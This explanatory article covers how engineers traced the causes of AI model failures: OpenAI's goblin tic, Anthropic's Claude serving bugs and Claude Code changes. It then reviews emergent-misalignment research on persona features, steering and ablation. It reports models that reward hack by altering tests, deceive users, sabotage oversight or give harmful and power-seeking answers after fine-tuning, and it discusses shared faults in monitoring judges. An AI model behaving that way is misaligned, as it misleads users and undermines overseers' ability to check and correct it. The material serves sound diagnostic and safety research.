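OpenAI examined outputs from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns to favour the kind that earn a high reward. Engineers compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of datasets. Differences in subject or difficulty between tasks cannot explain this result, because each comparison stayed within one task. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets,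 but the smallest number that fits is 21, with the creature outputs tending to score higher in 16. If the reward tended to score neither kind of output higher and the datasets were independent, the chance of seeing this in 16 or more of 21 datasets would be only 1.3%.

This comparison is still observational. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and rescoring the output would have tested whether the reward favoured the word itself. The difference matters for the repair because a reward for playfulness could also encourage mentions of other creatures. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

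Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a transfer, in which a model whose better-scoring programs contained helper functions began to write elaborate ones even where they broke a naming rule. But the parallel rises could also have a different common cause, such as another reward that favoured whimsical metaphors in both conditions.

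Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish between these explanations. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a hidden trait that spread to a model through a judge's scores. The researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, which was a few per cent of its variance. The trait stopped spreading in both setups they tested, although the rest of the reward still changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports no comparable experiment for the goblins.

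OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But this intervention changed the instructions users could select, not the trained model. Switching Nerdy's users to responses that mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate would alone have reduced mentions by about 66%, whatever had caused the habit in training.

GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The habit could therefore occur without those instructions. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before identifying the reward, and later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the model's fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs become training examples and make the habit more common. Removing the reward after it had shaped those examples would have left the goblins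 in them, so an engineer who tried only that could have wrongly ruled out the reward as a cause.

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. If later models mention fewer goblins, the filter alone could explain it. In Codex, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an instruction that suppresses the habit without removing its source. The day before OpenAI published its explanation, Ethan Mollick guessed from this instruction that the model "would otherwise mention goblins a lot", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI has since published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare the model's behavior with and without it.

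The Nerdy reward is therefore a likely source of much of the habit, but the evidence is mostly observational because OpenAI's interventions either left the reward unchanged or changed it together with the training data.

### One decline and three bugs

In August 2025, users reported that Claude's answers were getting worse. The reports looked like ordinary variation at first, and later like one diffuse decline. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, and traced the reports to three bugs that overlapped in time:

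| Bug | Began | Models | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 and 12 September |

Sonnet 4 may have had all three problems at the end of August. Anyone who pooled its failures from that week could have found garbled text, broken code and generally poor answers, and inferred that they had a single cause.

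The platforms differed much more clearly. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect these outside platforms. A defect in the model should have appeared wherever the model ran, so these differences pointed to the servers.

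Routing also gave users contradictory experiences. Once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. If 16% of messages went to the wrong servers and each message were routed independently, a user who sent 20 messages would have a 97% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. If routing never changed within a conversation, 16% of such users would have all 20 messages sent to a wrong server, and the other 84% would have none. The real system was somewhere between these extremes, so one user could see several tasks fail together while another had no trouble on the same day.

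The routing bug initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints spiked more than three weeks later, on 29 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Undoing that change would probably have reduced the complaints, and an engineer might then have stopped looking without finding the bug.

The compiler bug had an even more misleading start date. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) in cases where the model should always have chosen it. Engineers added a workaround. They later learned that different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025, they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which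 they thought was no longer needed.

The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. The software saved time by using an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault could therefore exist without a visible correlation, as when two influences cancel. Failures began when engineers deployed a repair and stopped when they rolled it back, although the approximate method was still faulty. Anthropic then replaced that method with an exact one.

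The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. An improvement in Sonnet 4 would not show whether this bug had affected it, because the model also benefited from the fixes for the other two bugs.

Anthropic's usual tests had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the tests were noisy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce the noise by comparing two versions of a model on each question instead of by overall score. Suppose both versions are right about half of the time and disagree on 10% of questions. Treating their scores as independent makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. An engineer who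 did this would need about 20,000 questions for a drop of one percentage point to equal two standard errors, compared with 4,000 using paired results. McNemar's test, which the paper adapts, counts only the questions on which the versions disagree and checks whether the old version is right on more than half of them.

Even this test can miss a fault that reaches few requests. If a routing error lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points. Testing the wrongly configured servers separately would reveal the full 10-point drop.

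### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic found that direct access to the models through its developer interface was unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the surrounding software rather than the models. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, also concluded that the models were not the cause.

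On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. A caching bug appeared on 26 March, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

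If these changes were the whole explanation, complaints should have eased between 10 and 16 April, at least among users who had installed the update. Anthropic did not publish complaint counts for those days, so outsiders cannot check this.

The caching bug may be the common cause of two symptoms that users had reported separately. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared older reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The deletions also made requests more expensive, because the requests no longer matched the copy of the conversation stored in the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

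If this explanation is right, both symptoms should be concentrated in sessions that resumed after a long pause between 26 March and 10 April. Among other sessions, forgetfulness should no longer predict fast-draining limits, unless the two share another cause. Engineers testing this would have to account for how many turns followed the pause, because both symptoms get worse with each turn. Anthropic explains the mechanism but does not report such a test.

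Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and involved message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking. This suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff were likely to miss it even when they tested the public version.

The 16 April instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One test showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing a line is an intervention, so the result doesn't depend on which users happened to receive that line. But running more tests makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. A drop in both models is less likely to be chance, though the same questions may have affected both.

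### A suspect with the right dates

Before Anthropic published its explanation, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) had blamed a different change. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's thinking in early March. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik posted an analysis that Claude had produced from the user's logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The share of thinking that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March, which was the date of the drop in quality according to a separate report.

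Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, not how much the model thought. He pointed instead to the lower default effort, which had arrived in the same week, and to a February change that let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think. If he is right, the timing of the display change matched the problem only because the company released it at about the same time as a change that did matter.

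benvanik's figures also raise a problem for Anthropic's later explanation. The number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, before any of the three changes. The February change to thinking could explain this, but Anthropic did not include it among the causes. The measure is noisy, though, since it had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February.

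The user also went from running one to three simultaneous sessions in February to running five to ten or more in early March. This could not have caused the February decline, but it makes the March figures hard to interpret. A script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. However, the user added each phrase the script looked for in response to a specific incident, so the lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

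### Exposure, timing and reversal

All three investigations compared people or requests exposed to a suspected cause with others that were not. The comparison is more informative when it also includes the period before the change. Suppose the monitor's coding failures rise from 6% to 18% in sessions with a new prompt, and from 6% to 10% in sessions without it. Something else, perhaps harder questions, probably added 4 percentage points in both groups, which leaves 8 for the prompt. This calculation assumes the other influence affected both groups equally. It would be wrong if the company had given the new prompt first to customers whose questions were becoming harder.

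Onset dates can rule out a cause that came too late, but they are rarely enough to identify the actual cause. If a company releases ten changes a day and can use complaints to date the decline only to within three days, about 30 changes will match. The true source may not be among them if, like the routing bug, it had already been causing failures at a low rate for weeks.

Reversing one change at a time separates the effects of changes introduced together, but it can miss causes that each produce the same failure on their own. Suppose a bad prompt line and a misconfigured server are each enough to make the coding task fail. Removing either one leaves the task failing, so an engineer might wrongly rule out both. She would have to remove both and then restore them one at a time. A successful reversal can also mislead, because engineers tend to act when complaints peak, and complaints would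 often have fallen anyway. Restoring the suspected change in a small random sample of test sessions would show whether the reversal fixed the problem.

Sometimes these methods find no dominant cause. OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025, and Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no conclusive large issue. Engineers linked users' feedback to the hardware that had served them, tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. This left fewer possible causes, but engineers can't tell which flag mattered when they remove many at once.

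The team also found a bug that made the model change language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. In one example, an English answer ended in Korean. Claude had produced stray Thai and Chinese characters weeks earlier, but the companies traced these similar symptoms to different faults in their own software.

### Accounts that companies write about themselves

A company that investigates its own product has records that nobody else can see, but it also has an interest in what the investigation concludes. An engineering executive told LeadDev that Anthropic's 2026 account appeared about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last repair. By then, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, according to Fortune (2026).

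It is also easier to recognise a source once someone has found it. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 detected the caching bug when engineers gave it the faulty code changes and enough surrounding code, whereas Opus 4.6 did not. We cannot tell how useful Opus 4.7 would have been in March without knowing how many correct changes it would also have flagged.

Published explanations may also leave out causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic did not address complaints that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. It also cites a user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. If those instructions did remain for some users, 20 April is the wrong cutoff for comparing their results before and after the repair.

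OpenAI's Codex investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a release on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Programs started by Codex did not receive the same environment variables (settings passed to a program) as programs started from the user's own command line. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI's developers merged a fix the next day. This fault cannot explain the earliest complaints, which began around 15 September, but it shows that an investigation that finds no large cause may have overlooked one.

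Outsiders can detect some changes without a company's help. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive periods of 24 requests. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes. The method shows when a change occurred, but not whether it came from the model or the servers, and it would miss a change to a product's prompt that did not affect the service being tested. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

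## Is one internal feature behind many kinds of misbehaviour?

The companies in these incidents traced failures to servers, prompts and rewards. The source can also be in a model's own computations. Researchers suspect this of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave in unrelated domains. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how such a model starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team found misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect, so the code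 alone does not explain it.

Suppose the company with the monitor fine-tuned its model on insecure code. The coding alarm should fire. But if the model also began to insert insults into translations, delete files during tool use and recommend dangerous drug doses, all four alarms would fire after training on only one of the tasks. One explanation is that the training strengthens a single feature inside the model, which is the common cause of all four kinds of misbehaviour.

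A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern in these numbers, like the belief coordinate in the small transformers, and a feature is a direction that becomes active on some recognisable kind of content. Researchers can intervene on a direction v, scaled to length 1, in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of v to the internal state h, and ablation removes the part of h that lies along v:

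steering: h → h + αv

ablation: h → h − (h · v)v

If a single feature causes the varied failures, it should become active before they appear. Steering an aligned model towards that feature should produce the failures, and ablating it in a misaligned model should reduce all of them together.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. To examine the model's internal states, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each state with a few active features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions, steered with each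 one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. This fits the first prediction, but the feature's activity could simply be a more sensitive measure than the score, which counts only clearly malicious answers.

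The strong reading of such results, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) presents as a hypothesis, is that persona directions are "gateway features" that determine which of many behaviours a model shows. But the toxic persona does not account for everything Wang and colleagues observed. Steering towards it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another, with those trained on code more likely to mention a desire for control and those trained on bad advice more likely to give harmful advice.

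Reward hacking gives a harder test. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments became misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that such hacks are acceptable, largely prevented the broader misalignment even though the model still learned to hack. As with the security course, the same behaviour had different consequences depending on how the training presented it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not give the same protection. Reward hackers trained on such documents scored differently from the inoculated ones (p = 0.008, the smallest value possible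 with four or five runs per group).

Wang and colleagues trained reward-hacking models that scored 0% on the main misalignment test but deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o version, so it worked as a warning. One of the deceptive behaviours was confidently answering questions that require tools the model does not have. Steering towards the toxic persona feature did not increase this behaviour, but steering towards a separate deception feature did. An engineer who saw the toxic persona feature become more active and removed it might therefore have left that behaviour unchanged.

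### Several features that each suffice

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of the 126 features they selected by hand, 25 produced misalignment in a healthy model. One, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never produced misalignment, so altering the model's internals is not enough by itself to cause it.

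However, steering with each of three features in Gemma 2 produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, and each feature produced a different kind. On the same question, one led to declarations of world domination, another to rigid rules for men and women, and the third to speeches rallying a movement. The amount by which fine-tuning had raised a feature's activity also did not correlate with how well steering with that feature worked.

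Steering shows that a feature can cause misbehaviour. This is weaker than showing that it did, as in the example of the smoker with lung cancer. The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a feature matches the mechanism that fine-tuning used.

Reducing misalignment by strengthening a feature also doesn't show that a lack of that feature caused the problem. Strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty lowered misalignment in the medically trained Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%, and strengthening one for claims to be an assistant lowered it in Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from a healthy Llama model and used it to cut the misalignment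 rate of a fine-tuned copy from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Similarly, the engineer could silence the monitor by sending every request to a healthy server, without finding the fault.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricted how much a set of features could change during fine-tuning. Restricting 42 features reduced misalignment by 95%. Restricting only the features that normally rise, or only those that normally fall, worked less well, which suggests that both groups contribute. Nadaf notes that the misalignment returned during a second pass through the training data.

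### One direction across different datasets

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues made a stronger case for a single source in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average internal state during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, steering an aligned model along this direction made it misaligned, and ablating the direction made many separately trained models better behaved. Directions from different datasets were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

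The datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports also shared a format, though: all were written as replies to someone seeking advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the similarity extends to other formats. In the language model Olmo, the medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. The shared format is therefore another possible common cause of the resemblance.

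Low similarity between two steering directions is not enough to show that there are two sources. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to a model's internal state do not affect its output. For small changes, steering along a vector v with strength α changes the output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so experiments on outputs cannot identify a unique direction. In tests on two models and five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, two methods found directions with similarities from −0.54 to 0.32 but nearly equal effects. Two directions will also look equivalent if neither has much effect, so this evidence is strongest where steering clearly changes the trait.

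Li and colleagues' ablation test is therefore more informative than the similarities they report. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had worked through one direction, either ablation should have lowered the rate. The test covers only one pair of datasets in a model that was rarely misaligned, but it shows that ablating a direction from one case can increase misalignment in another.

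The evidence for shared machinery is better within the advice datasets. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on the medical, financial and sports datasets. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that carry out a transformer's attention operation, by how far they pushed the internal state towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

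They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers. Such interchangeability is expected if the models share a mechanism, and similarity alone could not show it. But the test used only nine questions, and the researchers chose the heads for all three models using answers written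 by the medically trained model, which could make the rankings more alike. Some heads may also rank highly after any fine-tuning on advice, so comparing the rankings with random ones may make their similarity look more significant than it is.

### Removing a feature before training

Most of these studies looked for a feature after the model had become misaligned, but Nadaf started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was not misaligned. He ran it on identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal state reflected how the model represented the speaker. He summarised these differences with four directions for each of four domains, including code. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale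 where random sets would score 0.0008 and identical sets 1.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the internal state throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the healthy model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4% as the dose increased, whereas adding a random direction had no effect. Nadaf had fixed the directions before any harmful training, so he could not have chosen them to fit the results of that training.

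Removing the directions may have done more than stop misbehaviour from spreading to other domains. The fine-tuned model normally gave the narrow bad advice on 90% of the relevant questions, but it gave none when the directions were removed during training. If the feature were only a link between bad advice in one domain and misbehaviour in others, the model should still have learned the bad advice. Nadaf cannot tell whether he removed a source of misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. His random control also matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity they normally carry, and removing directions that carry more activity can do more damage.

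Two results make it unlikely that Nadaf had simply broken the model. The average coherence score of its answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. Misalignment also still fell to zero when he removed only the part of the directions that did not overlap with the one representing the model's role as an assistant. Neither result explains the loss of the narrow behaviour.

Removing the directions after the model was already misaligned cut misalignment by only 36% (95% interval 17–52%). If those directions carried the whole effect, removing them should have eliminated it. Either the trained model also misbehaves through other mechanisms, or the intervention is less effective at that stage, and Nadaf's data are not enough to tell which. His result is therefore stronger evidence that a shared source is involved when misalignment forms than that one sustains it afterward.

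It also does not settle the conflict with Li and colleagues over code. Nadaf found that code shares the common directions in the healthy model. But the models he fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8–5.2% of the time, no more often than those trained on the educational version (4.5–8.0%).

### Mediator and origin

A mediator carries the influence of one variable to another. For example, a feature would be a mediator if bad training data strengthened it and it then caused four kinds of failure. Steering sets the feature directly, so it can show that the feature causes the failures but not what strengthened the feature. The data may be the root cause even if ablating the feature prevents every failure, just as a reward was the likely source of the goblin references that spread through OpenAI's models.

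A feature's "origin" can mean either what created it or what made it more active. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their original training text, and that fine-tuning then amplifies some of them. Vetter and colleagues looked for such text by measuring which of a million web documents most strongly activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, domination and manipulation, as well as sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. But fine-tuning Gemma 3 on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material raised the rate of coherent misalignment to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents.

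This experiment shows that both the subject matter and the form or wording of the data help switch the feature on. It does not show that such documents created the feature. Vetter and colleagues did not have the models' training data, and testing the idea would require training a model from scratch without such text. Nadaf also leaves the question open, because he took his directions from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and that training could have created or sharpened them.

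Examples in a prompt can also cause broad misalignment, without changing the model's parameters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), presenting harmful answers as demonstrations to follow, instead of as documents, raised broad misalignment by 30.0 percentage points for financial examples and 31.6 for sports. An engineer who found an active persona feature and checked only the training data could therefore miss a source in the conversation.

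A mediating feature can still help an investigator find the origin of the failures. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines feature directions with estimates of how each training example affects the model to trace which examples produced a trait. Suppressing the feature may be enough to stop the failures in the current model, but keeping them out of the next one requires finding and removing what activated the feature.

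### Whether "persona" names one mechanism

If a single feature controlled every kind of misbehaviour, and each kind became more common as the feature grew stronger, two fine-tuned versions of one model with the same overall misalignment rate would have the feature at the same strength, and so the same rate of each kind of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly equal overall rates often had very different mixtures of these behaviours. Some of the variation could come from differences between the original models, but Wang and colleagues found different mixtures even among versions of GPT-4o.

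The natural alternative to a single feature is a small family of related ones, such as features for toxic and sarcastic characters, that different datasets activate in different proportions. This explanation fits the evidence better, but it no longer implies that one repair would fix everything. It also predicts much less if features can be added to explain each new mixture.

Some broad patterns of misbehaviour may involve no shared feature. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on advice that was appropriate in its setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check it. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, and their misalignment rate on privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Training on sex selection in animal breeding led to discriminatory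 advice about people. Each dataset mainly affected its matching domain, and the researchers isolated a separate internal vector for each. If a company trained a model on both datasets at once, its answers on privacy and equality would both get worse because of the same training run, without any single feature inside the model causing both changes.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models misbehaved less on questions whose internal representation was further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. In a comparison of four models, telling the original model to be evil produced no such pattern on average, although in Olmo the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning. A shared feature could still explain the correlation after fine-tuning, because questions closer to the training data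 might activate it more strongly.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes adding a second training goal that preserves the original model's answers to questionnaires in various roles. If harmful fine-tuning still made the assistant malicious while those answers stayed the same, this damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

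The measurements are open to doubt. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judging models and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after fine-tuning on odd but harmless data, so when the effect is small, part of it may come from unusual training of any kind. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the misalignment is. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, similarly quick recoveries depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Nadaf replies that the flaw lay in the answers written for that paper's own recovery experiments and does not explain the original misalignment.

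### Separating one feature from several

Correlated activity cannot settle the question, because one training run can strengthen several features at once. A better experiment would remove two candidate features separately and together, and score each kind of failure on its own. Suppose that after harmful fine-tuning the monitor's four tasks each fail 30% of the time, up from 2%, and that the candidates are a feature for malice, M, and a feature for sarcasm, S. Three hypotheses then predict different results:

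| Hypothesis | Only M removed | Only S removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M causes all four failures | All 2% | All 30% | All 2% |
| M causes coding and tool-use failures, S the other two | Coding and tool use 2%, others 30% | Coding and tool use 30%, others 2% | All 2% |
| Either feature is enough for all four | All 30% | All 30% | All 2% |

An engineer who removed only M and averaged the results over the four tasks would see 2%, 16% or 30% in the three cases. She could easily mistake 16% for a partly successful removal of a single source. In the third case she would wrongly conclude that M was not responsible, as could happen with the bad prompt line and the misconfigured server, either of which was enough to make the coding task fail.

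If M works entirely through S, removing either one stops all the failures. She can detect this by removing one feature and forcing the other on. Forcing M on with S removed would have no effect, but forcing S on with M removed would bring the failures back.

She should fix both candidates before the harmful training, as Nadaf did, and compare the effect of removing each one with that of removing an unrelated direction that is normally just as active. The training data should include both code and advice, so that she doesn't mistake a shared format for a shared cause. She also needs to check that the model can still do its ordinary work and portray a villain when a user asks.

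Domingues and colleagues' benchmark scores eight behaviours separately and, for 12 of its 13 datasets, includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. Haseeb and Tahir used replacements and transplants to intervene on models, but they measured misalignment as a single quantity. Applying their interventions to the benchmark's models would show whether removing one feature returns all eight behaviours to their original rates, and whether a transplant from a model trained on advice can restore the behaviours in a model trained on code.

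## When the monitors share a fault

Gupta and colleagues rescored misaligned answers and found that a measured failure rate can depend heavily on the judge. The monitor's alarms have the same weakness because they rely on something to decide whether an answer is wrong, such as an answer key, a grading program or another language model. If all four tasks use the same judge, a single mistake in it can set off all four alarms while the model and its servers work normally. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose after people corrected a few grading errors by hand, according to Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*.

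### Two explanations for the same alarms

The network now needs separate nodes for the state of the system and the state of the monitor. Let S₁ be 1 if the model's coding answers are really wrong today, with S₂, S₃ and S₄ for the other tasks. Let M be 1 if the shared grading is faulty, for example because someone has edited the judge's prompt. The serving fault H has an arrow to each S, and each alarm has two parents, its own S and the shared M:

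H → Sᵢ → Aᵢ ← M

P(h, m, s₁, …, s₄, a₁, …, a₄) = P(h) P(m) × P(s₁ | h) P(a₁ | s₁, m) × … × P(s₄ | h) P(a₄ | s₄, m)

The engineer sees only the alarms, so she can't tell a serving fault from a grading fault that sets them off equally often. Suppose each fault occurs on 2% of days and sets off each alarm with probability 0.60. After four alarms, the probability of a serving fault is then about one half instead of 0.998. More tasks would not help her tell the faults apart. If 12 of 20 alarms fired, she could be almost certain that something was wrong, but the two faults would still be equally likely.

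Unanimous alarms can be a reason to suspect the grading. A wrong answer key might set off each alarm with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the serving fault. If the two faults were equally common, four alarms would make a wrong key about 6 times as likely as the serving fault, since (0.95 / 0.60)⁴ ≈ 6.

The pattern of disagreements does not reliably show which monitors share a fault. Medical researchers have this problem when they compare several diagnostic tests and cannot be certain who is ill. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, the first two of which shared errors among the sick. They fitted a model like the one for the monitor's four alarms, in which a single hidden state explains all the correlations. A standard check of the correlations this model left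 unexplained identified the right pair in only 12.1% of the datasets. In 64.9%, it wrongly identified the other two tests. The fitted model tended to treat agreement between tests as evidence of accuracy, and usually overestimated how often the first two detected the disease.

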